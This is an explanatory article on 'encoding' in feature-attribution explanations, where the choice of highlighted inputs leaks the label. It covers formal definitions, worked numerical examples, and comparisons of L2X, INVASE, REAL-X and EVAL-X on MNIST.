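# Encoding in feature-attribution explanations: how an explanation can predict more than the inputs it highlights

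## How feature attributions are made and scored

A feature attribution explains a prediction by marking the parts of the input that the prediction depends on, such as pixels in an image, words in a sentence or measurements in a patient's record. Researchers have used attributions to show that a COVID-19 detector for chest radiographs can rely on signals unrelated to physiology, and to discover a new class of antibiotics.

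Some feature attributions have a fault called encoding, in which the choice of which inputs to highlight reveals the answer, although the highlighted inputs themselves do not. Scoring such an explanation by how well it predicts the answer will rate it too highly. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) formally defines encoding as a statistical dependence between the answer and the choice of inputs.

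### From scores to a selection

To judge from a chest X-ray whether the heart is enlarged, radiologists compare the widest horizontal diameter of the heart with that of the chest cavity and look at the heart's contour. A sensible attribution should therefore give high scores to pixels along the margins of the heart and chest. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) expected this pattern when they tested several methods on such images in *Have We Learned to Explain?*

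Text works the same way. Suppose a model classifies the review "The film was long but wonderful" as positive. An attribution method might give "wonderful" a score of 0.7, "long" 0.2, "but" 0.1 and the other three words 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the general form, in which the method returns one number per input and the numbers divide credit for the prediction among the inputs. Some methods also give negative numbers to inputs that count against the prediction.

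To choose what to highlight, researchers usually rank the inputs by score and keep the top few. In the review, keeping the top third of the words leaves "long" and "wonderful", while keeping the top sixth leaves only "wonderful". The same scores can therefore give different explanations, depending on the cut-off. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) uses the word "explanation" only for the subset that remains after the cut. Other methods skip the scores and output a subset directly.

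The inputs x are a list of d values, and the label y is what someone wants to predict from them, such as whether a heart is enlarged or a review is positive. An explanation method is a function e that takes x and returns a list of d zeros and ones, with a 1 for each input it highlights. This list, e(x), is called the selection, or mask. For a selection v, x_v stands for the highlighted values. Puli and colleagues define the explanation as the pair (v, x_v).

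With three inputs, x = [a, b, c], and the mask e(x) = [0, 1, 1], the explanation is

([0, 1, 1], [b, c]).

One can also write it as a masked input, [mask, b, c], where "mask" is a special symbol outside the range of real values, so that a hidden input does not look like an input that is zero. Both forms contain the same information.

The explanation has to keep the positions because the same number can mean different things in different positions. Puli and colleagues give the example of predicting death from vital signs, where a heart rate above 110 occurs in healthy people but a body temperature of 110 °F is almost always fatal. Keeping the positions also lets whoever receives the explanation draw conclusions from either the mask or the values.

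### Methods that start afresh and methods that train a selector

Most well-known methods run a separate computation for each input they explain. Gradient methods take the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature of the input, such as a pixel, to measure how strongly a small change in that feature would affect the output. Integrated Gradients averages these derivatives at points between a reference, often a black image, and the real image. Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, takes the gradient at an intermediate layer instead of at the pixels. Perturbation methods hide parts of the input one after another and record the effect on the output.

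LIME and SHAP also work by removing inputs. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results, whose coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which treats the inputs as players in a team and scores each one by its average contribution to the teams it could join. Both methods need many runs of the model for a single explanation, so they are slower than computing gradients.

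A newer family of methods, of which L2X and INVASE are the best known, trains one model, the selector, to take in any x and output a mask. A second model, the predictor, predicts y from the masked input. Training adjusts the selector so that the predictor does well from few inputs. L2X fixes the number of inputs in advance, while INVASE penalizes each input kept. After training, each explanation takes a single pass through the selector. Jethani and colleagues call these methods amortized because the computation spent on training is shared across all later explanations.

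Different methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Anyone using an attribution therefore has to decide which one to trust.

### Explaining the data or explaining a model

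The question of what matters for a prediction can be about the world or about a particular model. A cardiologist may want to know which parts of an electrocardiogram carry information about diabetes, while an engineer may want to know which parts a trained network uses, including any it uses wrongly. If the network ignores an informative stretch of the signal, the cardiologist's explanation should include that stretch and the engineer's should leave it out.

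Puli and colleagues observe that the literature often blends explaining the data with explaining a model, and they separate the two by where the labels come from. To explain the data, one draws inputs and labels together from the population. To explain a model, one draws the inputs from the population but each label from the model's predicted probabilities. If the model gives a patient a 70 percent chance of diabetes, that patient's label is "diabetes" in 70 percent of the draws, whatever the patient's real condition.

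After that step, the mathematics is the same in both cases, so the scores below apply to either, with q(y, x) denoting the joint distribution of x and y.

### Why the grade is a prediction

An explanation can seldom be tested against the correct one, because the correct one is rarely known. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Experts can annotate some images, though this takes time and money. In other cases, the experts don't know the answer either. For example, neural networks can predict diabetes from an electrocardiogram, but practitioners cannot yet say what in the signal indicates it (Jethani and colleagues, 2023).

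Researchers grade explanations by testing how well the label can be predicted from parts of the input. If the highlighted inputs are the ones that matter, the label should be easy to predict from them and hard to predict from the rest. This test doesn't require an expert, but it does require a predictor that can work with part of an input and a way to turn its predictions into a score.

The score may be plain accuracy, but much of the work on encoding uses the log-likelihood, which also takes account of the predictor's confidence. This is the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label, averaged over all cases and measured in nats. A predictor that gave the true label a probability of 0.9 scores log 0.9 = −0.11 for that case, while a probability of 0.1 would score −2.30. The highest possible score is zero, which requires giving the true label a probability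 of 1 in every case.

The baseline is the score of a predictor that has no inputs. It does best by giving each label a probability equal to its overall frequency, which yields an average score of −H(y). Here H(y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain the label is before the inputs are known. For a binary label that is 1 half the time, every case scores log 0.5, so the baseline is −0.69. An input that justifies 70 percent confidence raises the average score to −0.61, and one that justifies 90 percent raises it to −0.33. No predictor that uses only the input can on average score above −H(y | x), minus the entropy that remains once the full input x is known.

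The baseline score depends on how common the label is. If only one patient in ten has a disease, a predictor with no inputs already scores −0.33, the same as a 90-percent-confident predictor on a balanced label. A log-likelihood is therefore little use for judging an explanation unless one knows the label's frequency.

### Three ways to predict from part of an input

The procedure that needs the least computation replaces every input outside the selection with a fixed value, such as zero or the average colour, then runs the original model on the result and checks its prediction. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, describe this as a common way to get a prediction out of a feature attribution. The reverse test, which is also common, blanks out the highlighted inputs and measures how far the prediction falls.

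But the model was not trained on images full of grey holes. Its output on them may be wrong because information is missing, or because the images look unlike anything in the training set. Hooker and colleagues measured how large this second effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard image network, correctly classifies 76.68 percent of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each image's pixels with a constant, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on images with 90 percent of the pixels missing reached 63.53 percent, so most of the information had survived the removal, but the first network could not use it.

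Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows.

1. Compute the importance scores for every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top-scoring fraction of pixels, say 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent, with the average value of their colour channel.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
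4. Repeat the training five times and average, since two runs never give quite the same network.

The better the attribution, the faster accuracy falls as the fraction of pixels removed grows. At best, the log-likelihood falls to −H(y), where the remaining pixels don't help predict the label. Hooker and colleagues also ran the procedure with randomly chosen pixels, as a baseline that any method should beat. Three popular methods, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did no better than this baseline and often did worse.

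The same paper supports retraining with a small experiment in which the informative inputs are known. Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 inputs, 4 of them informative, and removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy soon dropped, which wrongly suggested that the order was good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75 percent of the inputs were gone and only informative ones remained. ROAR has trouble with redundancy, because accuracy may not change until every copy of a piece of information has been removed. This is one reason to test after removing several different fractions of the inputs.

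A variant called KAR, "keep and retrain", keeps the highlighted pixels and removes the others. Hooker and colleagues found that it hardly distinguished between attribution methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) names eleven papers that used ROAR to benchmark attribution methods, but describes the choice of metric as still contentious. ROAR takes a lot of computation because each attribution method needs its own set of newly trained networks. It also has a weakness related to encoding, because the new network trains on one method's masks and can learn to predict from the shape of the mask as well as from the pixels.

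Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X, in 2021, to close off that route. It trains a single predictor on random masks. For each training example, flip a fair coin for every input; hide the input on tails and keep it on heads. Write r for the resulting mask and m(x, r) for the masked input. Training then adjusts the predictor p to maximise

the average, over examples (x, y) and random masks r, of log p(y | m(x, r)).

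Because the coins take no account of x or y, these masks hold no information about the label, and the predictor has only the visible values to learn from. A perfectly trained predictor would give, for any subset v, the true probability of the label given those values, q(y | x_v). To score an explanation method, apply it to held-out examples, pass the masked inputs to the predictor, and compute

the average, over examples (x, y), of log p(y | x_v), where v = e(x).

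The same predictor can evaluate every method under comparison without retraining. It can also evaluate each method at different shares of inputs kept. In the 2023 paper, Jethani and colleagues increase that share from 0 to 100 percent, record the log-likelihood along the way, and use the area under the resulting curve as the score.

No real predictor is perfectly trained, though. In 2021 Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models, each trained on one subset of inputs, and found similar results. This check is harder to repeat on large inputs. If a fair coin flip decides whether to keep each pixel of a 784-pixel image, almost every training mask keeps about half of the pixels, and a mask that keeps only one will practically never occur. The predictor therefore has to extrapolate for very small selections.

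### An explanation that predicts too well

Puli and colleagues illustrate encoding with a doctor who must explain which entries in a patient's record point to bacterial pneumonia rather than a common cold. The record holds symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, as well as the patient's height and hair colour. An explanation method could compute the probability of pneumonia from the whole record, then highlight height if the probability is high and hair colour if it is not.

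Neither input is related to pneumonia. Yet anyone who knows the rule can diagnose the patient from which of the two the method highlighted, without reading its value, and will be right exactly as often as someone who uses the full record. A doctor who does not know the rule and sees only that the explanation predicts well may conclude that height matters in pneumonia.

Suppose that half the patients have pneumonia, and that the full record always allows 90 percent confidence one way or the other. Predicting from the explanation, including its mask, then gives a log-likelihood of −0.33, the same as predicting from the full record. Predicting from the highlighted values alone gives −0.69, the same as predicting with no information. A network retrained on these masked records could reach −0.33 by learning that a visible height indicates pneumonia. An ideal EVAL-X predictor would score −0.69,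 because the random masking in its training left height visible equally often for patients with colds and patients with pneumonia.

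## When the choice of inputs carries information about the label

In the pneumonia example, knowing that the patient is 170 cm tall leaves the chance of pneumonia at 50 percent, but knowing that the method highlighted height raises it to 90 percent. Puli and colleagues define encoding by comparing what someone can predict from the highlighted values with what they can predict from the whole explanation.

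### The definition

Take one particular explanation (v, a), where v is the selection and a is the list of values at the selected positions. An input x produces this explanation if the method selects v for it and if its values at those positions equal a. In symbols,

{x : x has the explanation (v, a)} = {x : e(x) = v} ∩ {x : x_v = a}.

The selection indicator, E_v, equals 1 when the method selects exactly the set v and 0 otherwise. If v contains only height, for example, an explanation that highlights both height and weight has E_v = 0. Since the two sides of the equation above describe the same inputs, the label has the same distribution on both:

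q(y | explanation = (v, a)) = q(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1).

The highlighted values alone give a different probability, q(y | x_v = a), which averages over every input with the values a, including those for which the method would have highlighted something else. In the pneumonia example, half of all patients who are 170 cm tall have the disease. The probability given the explanation covers only the 170 cm patients whose height the method highlighted, and 90 percent of them have it.

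An explanation method encodes if, for a set of explanations (v, a) with probability above zero, the label depends on E_v once the values are known:

y is not independent of E_v, given x_v = a.

This means that, for someone who already knows the values, learning E_v changes the probabilities of the label, and learning the label changes the probabilities of E_v. For example, if a doctor knows only that a patient is 170 cm tall, there is a 50 percent chance that the method highlighted height. If the doctor also learns that the patient has pneumonia, the chance rises to 90 percent.

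The probability must be above zero, which excludes isolated exceptions such as a single exact value of a continuous measurement, but not every explanation has to encode. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a shop that sells ice cream on days of at least 25 °C and none on colder days. Suppose temperature is the only input, and a method highlights it on cold days and nothing on warm ones. On a cold day the explanation might show 18 °C, which is enough to conclude that there were no sales. On a warm day the explanation is blank, and anyone who knows the rule can infer from the blank that there were sales.

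If 60 percent of days are warm, someone who sees no input values would put the chance of sales at 60 percent. Knowing that the method highlighted nothing raises it to 100 percent. Only the warm-day explanations therefore encode, but that is enough for the method as a whole to count as encoding.

### A test in two parts

Puli and colleagues prove that the definition is equivalent to two conditions both holding for some selection v and set of values a that the method produces with positive probability.

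1. The values do not settle the selection: q(E_v = 1 | x_v = a) is less than 1.
2. The selection adds information about the label: q(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) differs from q(y | x_v = a, E_v = 0).

The first condition means that the method selects v for some inputs with the values a but not for others, so something outside the highlighted values must have affected the choice. When the condition fails, the values determine the selection, so the selection cannot add any information beyond them.

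For instance, a method might highlight only body temperature when it is above 40 °C, and both temperature and heart rate otherwise. The selection is related to illness because it depends on whether the patient has a high fever. But the method does not encode, because every explanation shows the temperature, which already determines the selection.

The first condition is not enough, because a selection can depend on something hidden that is irrelevant to the label. Puli and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset of four inputs. The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One of the first two inputs contains the label plus random noise, and the other contains only noise. A fair coin flip decides which is which, and the third input records the result, with x3 = 0 if the label is in x1 and x3 = 1 if it is in x2. The fourth input is unrelated noise.

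The first example is a method that highlights x1 when x3 = 0 and x2 when x3 = 1. It always highlights the input that contains the label, but never x3. If it highlights x1 and x1 = 2, someone who doesn't know whether x1 contains the label or only noise should put the probability that the label is 1 at 0.73. Someone who knows that the method highlights x1 only when it contains the label should put it at 0.82. The selection adds information about the label, so this method encodes.

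A second method highlights x1 when x4 is positive and x2 otherwise. The first condition still holds, because the value of x1 does not determine whether x4 is positive. But the choice of x1 reveals only the sign of x4, which is unrelated to the label whatever the value of x1, so the second condition fails. The probability stays at 0.73, and the method does not encode. Its explanations are still poor, since half the time it highlights an input that contains only noise.

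Neither x3 nor x4 predicts the label by itself, since knowing where the label is stored does not help in guessing whether it is 0 or 1. Testing the hidden input alone would therefore not distinguish these two methods. They differ only when the hidden input is combined with the highlighted value, because x3 determines how strongly that value indicates the label, so both the definition and the test compare probabilities given x_v.

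### A worked example

Puli and colleagues also give an example that can be calculated by hand. The inputs x1, x2 and x3 are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If x3 = 1, the label copies x1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value. If x3 = 0, it copies x2 in the same way. This makes x3 a control-flow input, which is an input that decides which other inputs determine the label. The explanation method highlights x1 when x3 = 1 and x2 when x3 = 0.

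Suppose that the explanation shows x1 = 1. Four inputs have this value, and they are equally likely.

| x3 | x2 | Input that the label copies | Probability that y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x1, which is 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | x1, which is 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | x2, which is 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | x2, which is 0 | 0.1 |

Someone who knows only that x1 = 1 has to average over all four rows:

q(y = 1 | x1 = 1) = (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.7.

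The method highlights x1 alone only when x3 = 1, which leaves the first two rows. With v as the set that contains only x1,

q(y = 1 | x1 = 1, E_v = 1) = (0.9 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.9.

In the other two rows, the method would have highlighted x2, and the label's probability averages 0.5. Both parts of the test therefore hold. Given x1 = 1, there is a 50 percent chance that the method selected x1, and the probability of the label is 0.9 if it did and 0.5 if it did not. The same calculation applies to every other explanation the method can produce, with 0 and 1, or x1 and x2, swapped where necessary.

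The log-likelihood shows how much this matters for evaluation. The highlighted input matches the label 90 percent of the time, because the method always picks the input that the label copies. A predictor that uses the selection gives the matching label a probability of 0.9, so it scores

0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.325 nats.

A predictor that uses only the value gives the matching label a probability of 0.7. It is still right 90 percent of the time, but it is less confident than it should be and scores

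0.9 × log 0.7 + 0.1 × log 0.3 = −0.441 nats.

The gap of 0.116 nats comes from the selection. A predictor with no information would score −0.693, so the selection accounts for just under a third of the total improvement. Since −0.325 is also the best possible score from all three inputs, an evaluation whose predictor can use the mask gives this explanation the maximum score. A user who sees only "x1 = 1" would reasonably conclude that x1 alone is enough to make a prediction with 90 percent confidence, but that prediction also requires x3.

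The same calculation for other explanation methods on this data gives the following scores.

| Inputs that the method highlights | Encodes? | Score from values and selection | Score from values alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 if x3 = 1, otherwise x2 | Yes | −0.325 | −0.441 |
| x3 and x1 if x3 = 1, otherwise x3 and x2 | No | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| All three | No | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| Always x1 | No | −0.611 | −0.611 |
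| Always x3 | No | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The second method is the same as the first, except that it also highlights x3. The selection still depends on x3, but a user can now see the value of x3, and therefore why the method chose x1 and why x1 is such good evidence.

Scoring from values alone does not remove all the benefit of encoding. The first method scores −0.441 on that measure, above the −0.611 for always showing x1, although each shows a single input. The first method uses x3 to choose which input to show, and this choice makes the highlighted value match the label more often.

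Puli and colleagues also applied the two-part test to simulated data, which they generated by adding two pure-noise inputs to this example. They built three explanation methods, one for each known kind of encoding. In position-based encoding, the location of the highlighted input indicates the label, as in the pneumonia example. In prediction-based encoding, the method predicts the label from the whole input and then highlights an input that indicates the same label. In marginal encoding, the selection depends on a control-flow input that the explanation leaves out, as in the first row of the table above.

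Puli and colleagues trained decision trees on 1,000 samples, some to predict E_v from the highlighted values and others to predict the label with and without the selection. If the highlighted values determined the selection, the trees predicting E_v could reach 100 percent accuracy. They reached 61 percent for position-based encoding and 51 percent for each of the other two methods. The label's distribution also changed with the selection for all three methods, so they all met both conditions.

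### What non-encoding guarantees

If a method does not encode, then for every explanation it produces, apart from a set with probability zero,

q(y | explanation = (v, a)) = q(y | x_v = a).

Puli and colleagues describe this as a "what you see is what you get" property. A user can interpret the highlighted values without knowing how the method chose them, and loses no information about the label by ignoring the selection. If a non-encoding explanation predicts the label well, the values in it must also predict the label well. For the same reason, it cannot leave out an input that affected the selection if knowing that effect would improve the prediction.

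An explanation can have this guarantee and still be useless. A method that highlights hair colour for every patient does not encode, because E_v is always 1 and carries no information. Always highlighting x3 in the worked example does not encode either, and it scores no better than having no inputs. A method that highlights the entire input also has a constant selection, so an explanation can avoid encoding without being short. Anyone comparing explanations therefore still has to measure how well they predict and how many inputs they use.

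Even a short, predictive and non-encoding explanation may not help someone understand how a model made a prediction. Puli and colleagues imagine a model that correctly answers "Eileen Gu" when asked who won the ski halfpipe at the X Games three years after her debut in 2021. A subset of the question, such as "ski halfpipe" and "3 years after her debut in 2021", might contain the words that matter, but it would not show the intermediate steps of adding three years to 2021 and recalling who won in 2024.

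### Where the definition applies

The definition covers methods that compute the selection from the input alone. Some attribution methods also use the true label, and can reveal information about it that the full input does not contain. Researchers call this problem label leakage. Puli and colleagues regard it as similar to encoding, but leave extending their definition to future work.

The definition also requires a selection of inputs, so it applies to real-valued scores only after a cut-off is chosen. The choice of cut-off can determine whether the explanation encodes. Suppose an attribution method in the worked example gives its highest score to whichever of x1 and x2 the label copies, and its second-highest to x3. Keeping only the top input gives the encoding explanation in the first row of the second table, but adding x3 gives the non-encoding explanation in the second row.

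Finally, whether a method encodes depends on whether it is meant to explain the data or a model. Suppose a model trained on the three-input data predicts from only x1 and x2. A method that uses x3 to choose between x1 and x2 still encodes the labels in the data, but it doesn't encode the model's labels, because x3 is unrelated to x1, x2 and anything the model predicts from them.

### A stricter definition

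Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) published almost the same definition a few months earlier in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*. They also compare the probability of the label given the selected values with its probability given those values and the fact that a particular method selected them. If the two differ, they say the method has label leakage. This use of the term differs from the one above, since the method need not have access to the true label. Their definition also covers methods that choose at random and so can make different selections for the same input.

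Their second requirement is that the selection must not give information about the values of the hidden inputs. They call a violation feature leakage. A method avoids both kinds of leakage only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it shows.

Their smallest example has two independent binary inputs, x1 and x2, whose sum is the label. The method shows x1 when both inputs are 1, x2 when exactly one is 1, and nothing when both are 0. Across the four equally likely input pairs, it shows three of the eight values. But each pair has a different explanation, so anyone who knows the rule can recover both inputs, and therefore the label, exactly.

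The two definitions give different results for the method that switches on noise. When it highlights x1, a user learns that x4 is positive, although x4 is hidden. This is feature leakage but not encoding, because the label is unrelated to x4. If the method flipped a coin instead of reading x4, there would be neither feature leakage nor encoding. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that hidden values should not be recoverable, because the purpose of a selection is to exclude them. They also argue that feature leakage leads to label leakage when features and labels are correlated. This second argument does not apply to the noise example, because the leaked feature is unrelated to the label.

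The stricter requirement severely restricts very short explanations. Suppose that a method must show exactly one of two inputs, x1 and x2, and that every combination of their values can occur. Under the requirement, whether it shows x1 may depend only on the value of x1, and whether it shows x2 only on the value of x2. But if the value of x1 affected whether the method shows x1, it would also affect whether the method shows x2, and x1 is hidden whenever x2 is shown. The same holds with the inputs swapped, so the method's choice cannot depend on the value of either input.

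Oosterhuis and colleagues build a method around this consequence, called sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR). The first input it uncovers is the same for every case, or random with fixed probabilities. Each later choice, including whether to stop, depends only on the values it has already uncovered, and it cannot hide an input again. In the worked example, SUWR could uncover x3 first and then use its value to decide between x1 and x2. This gives the two-input explanation that reaches −0.325 without encoding.

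They also used their definition to test existing methods. They generated all 1,024 combinations of ten binary inputs and set the label to the square of x1x2 + x3x4 + x5x6 + x7x8 + x9x10. Because they knew the full distribution, they could closely approximate the lowest prediction error possible without leakage for each number of inputs shown. The selector methods L2X, INVASE and REAL-X had errors below this limit. So did TabNet, which selects inputs and predicts from them within a single network. It predicted the label perfectly from only two inputs. No two of these inputs contain enough information to determine the label, so the rest of the information must have come from the selection.

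### Whether the predictor has to read the mask

Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X in 2021 to prevent encoding by training the selector against a predictor that has learned from random masks. Oosterhuis and colleagues conclude that it leaks, but Ellinson and colleagues list it among the methods that avoid leakage. They disagree partly because they are looking for different things. Ellinson and colleagues are concerned with a predictor that learns to read the mask, which REAL-X's training prevents. The definitions used by Puli and colleagues and by Oosterhuis and colleagues apply to the selection itself, whether or not any predictor reads it. The worked example shows that a selection can leak without the predictor reading the mask, since a selection based on x3 raises the score even of a predictor that uses only the values.

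Ellinson and colleagues study the loss that a selector and predictor minimise in training, which combines the prediction error with a penalty for each input shown. The predictor is supposed to use only the values of the selected inputs, but it receives the masked input, which also reveals which positions are blank. They prove that this difference can make an encoding selection the better solution. The result applies when the label depends on an input only through the range that its value falls in, for example if ice cream sales depend only on whether the temperature is above or below 25 °C.

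The proof takes a selector that highlights every important input and modifies it to omit any temperature in the warm range. The new predictor treats a blank in that position as a sign of warm weather. The predictions are exactly as good as before, but the explanation for a warm day has one fewer input and so incurs a smaller penalty. The new pair therefore has a lower total loss, and training that succeeds in minimising that loss will not produce the original pair.

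The selector can use any of the ranges this way, so it can hide the input at least as often as the most common range occurs. If 60 percent of days are warm, it can hide temperature on 60 percent of days without losing accuracy. These solutions exist, but Ellinson and colleagues note that training may fail to find them.

Their own method, also called Hide&Seek, tries to remove the signal by replacing hidden values with random draws from each input's usual distribution, so that the predictor does not see a fixed blank. But a person who receives the explanation still sees which inputs the method highlighted. One still has to apply the definition to the finished explanations to find out whether that choice carries information about the label.

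## Digits classified from a single pixel

In 2021, Jethani and colleagues applied L2X to images of handwritten digits and limited it to highlighting one pixel per image. Its predictor still classified 96.0 percent of the test images correctly. The brightness of a single pixel is far too little to tell ten digits apart this reliably, so most of the information must have come from which pixel L2X highlighted. Jethani and colleagues traced the fault to the way L2X trains its selector and predictor together, as INVASE also does.

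### Why researchers train selectors

A trained selector can be much faster than SHAP. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that SHAP takes around 27 seconds to explain one 32 × 32 colour image. At that rate, 60,000 images would take almost 19 days. The paper also reports that, on a table with 13 features per person, SHAP took about a second per explanation and a trained explainer took 0.00015 seconds. *Can We Learn to Explain Chest X-Rays?* gives large databases of high-resolution medical images as a case in which computation time matters.

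Chuang and colleagues warn that trained explainers may gain speed at the expense of quality, because they learn a general pattern instead of working out each case separately. Encoding is a different problem, because a selector can do very well at its training task and still encode.

### Two models with one objective

*Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced L2X to explain the predictions of an existing model. The selector gives every input a weight and uses the weights to draw a fixed number, k, of inputs to show the predictor. The predictor is trained to reproduce the original model's predictions. The same procedure explains a dataset when the dataset's labels replace those predictions.

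*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number of highlighted inputs vary from one example to the next. Its selector gives each input its own probability of being shown, and a separate random draw for each input then determines whether it is shown. A third network, the baseline, makes the selector's training less noisy without changing the selector's or predictor's objective.

The two methods have different origins, but Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, show that they fit the same mathematical framework. Write s for a mask that the selector draws, |s| for the number of inputs it shows, and m(x, s) for the masked input. Training adjusts both the selector and the predictor p to maximise

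the average, over examples (x, y) and masks s, of log p(y | m(x, s)) − λ|s|.

The number λ sets the penalty for each input shown. In L2X, every mask shows k inputs, so the penalty is constant and has no effect. The objective measures how well the predictor does and how few inputs it receives, but not whether the values of those inputs are evidence for the label.

A small example shows how a code can develop. Suppose the task is to tell 3s from 8s, which are equally common, and the selector can highlight only pixel A or pixel B. Neither pixel's value changes from image to image, so the values don't help tell the digits apart. The selector starts with random weights, and by chance it highlights A for 60 percent of the 3s and 40 percent of the 8s.

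The predictor learns from these masks that an image has a 60 percent chance of being a 3 if A is visible and a 40 percent chance if B is visible. For a 3, highlighting A now scores log 0.6 = −0.51, and highlighting B scores log 0.4 = −0.92. Training therefore shifts the selector towards A for 3s and, for the same reason, towards B for 8s. Once the selector highlights A for 90 percent of the 3s and 10 percent of the 8s, the predictor raises the probability of a 3 given A to 0.9, and the two scores become −0.11 and −2.30. This wider gap strengthens the shift, which continues until the selector highlights A for every 3 and B for every 8.

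This is position-based encoding. The selector has already classified the image, and the predictor only has to look up the class assigned to the visible pixel's position.

### Why one input can be enough

Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution to the joint objective never highlights more than one input if the full input determines the label, there are no more classes than inputs, and the penalty grows with every input highlighted.

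We can show why by starting with any selector and predictor and assigning a different input to each class. With digits, pixel 1 could stand for 0, pixel 2 for 1, and so on. We then change the selector as follows.

1. If it highlighted nothing in an example, leave that example alone.
2. If it highlighted one or more inputs, highlight only the input assigned to the example's class. The selector can do this because it receives the full input, which determines the class.
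3. Let the predictor read the class from the position and give it a probability of 1.

No predictor can do better on the changed examples, and the score on the others is unchanged. The penalty decreases wherever the old selector highlighted two or more inputs. Any pair of models whose selector does this with nonzero probability is therefore not the best solution.

Any assignment of pixels to classes works, even if each digit's pixel lies in a corner that is black in every image. The selector can also reduce the penalty a little more by highlighting nothing for one of the classes, since a blank mask is as recognisable as any other. A code can therefore replace all the important inputs with an irrelevant one, whereas Ellinson and colleagues' later result about the warm days showed that a code can remove an important input from an explanation.

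The choice of one pixel from the 784 in a digit image can encode up to log₂ 784 = 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. The extra capacity also helps with noisy labels, which the proof does not cover. If the label is yes or no, the selector could compute the probability of "yes" from the full image and signal it through the pixel's position, in steps of about 0.13 percentage points. The predictor would then do almost as well as one that sees the whole image.

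The same thing can happen with explanations that are not masks. LIME fits a separate linear model around each input, and a network could learn to produce that model's coefficients in a single pass. Jethani and colleagues point out that the network could encode the label in the coefficients. It could first classify the input and then produce coefficients that make the linear model output that class.

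### How the position stays visible

The code works only if the predictor can tell which pixel the selector highlighted. The proof assumes that hidden inputs receive a value outside the range of real ones, so the predictor can always distinguish them from visible pixels. L2X, however, hides inputs by multiplying them by zero, so a highlighted pixel whose value is already zero looks the same as a hidden one.

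Whether this matters for digits depends on how one scales the images. The original pixel values run from 0 for black to 255 for white, and Senetaire and colleagues report that Jethani and colleagues divided them by 255, which leaves the black background at zero. L2X's predictor would then receive the same entirely black image whichever background pixel L2X highlighted, so the code with black corner pixels would fail.

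A code can still use the lit pixels, which are about 149 of the 784 pixels (19 percent) in an average digit image. Suppose someone assigns each pixel position to one of the ten digits at random. To signal a 3, the selector highlights one lit pixel whose position is assigned to 3. With 149 lit pixels, the chance that none of them is assigned to 3 is 0.9¹⁴⁹, or about one in 6.6 million. With 50 lit pixels, it is about one in 200. Training could improve on a random assignment by giving each digit positions where it usually has ink.

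So the experiment does not quite match the assumptions of the proof, but encoding can still occur. Because of the difference, the highlighted pixel will usually lie on the digit, which makes the explanation look more reasonable than a highlighted corner would.

### Training the predictor on random masks

In REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues keep the two models but give them separate objectives. Each training step works as follows.

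1. Flip a fair coin for every input to get a random mask r. Adjust the predictor to raise log p(y | m(x, r)).
2. Draw a mask s from the selector's probabilities. Adjust the selector to raise log p(y | m(x, s)) − λ|s|, but leave the predictor alone.

The predictor trains on random masks, never on the selector's. In the example with 3s and 8s, random masks show pixel A equally often for both digits, so the predictor gives each digit a probability of 0.5 when only A is visible, and likewise when only B is visible. Highlighting either pixel scores log 0.5 = −0.69 whatever the digit, so the selector can raise its score only by highlighting pixels whose values help the predictor.

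One can also fully train the predictor before starting to train the selector. Jethani and colleagues found that this works about as well, which makes sense because the predictor's training doesn't depend on the selector.

It might be easier to train several L2X or INVASE models and keep the one that EVAL-X rates highest, but Jethani and colleagues object that this relies on the training going badly. If the best solution to the joint objective encodes, a model that does not encode must have missed that solution in training, so better optimisation would make such models harder to find.

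REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, but its selector can still encode by basing its choice of inputs on one it hides, as with x3 in the worked example.

### Results on handwritten digits

Jethani and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They added a control called BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation technique and penalty as REAL-X but trains its selector and predictor jointly. If REAL-X did better only because of its optimisation technique, BASE-X should do equally well.

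For each method, the researchers tried several limits or penalties and chose the one that highlighted the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within five percentage points of the 97.8 percent reached by a model that sees the whole image. L2X easily met this condition with a limit of one pixel, the smallest they tried.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the EVAL-X predictor |
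|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

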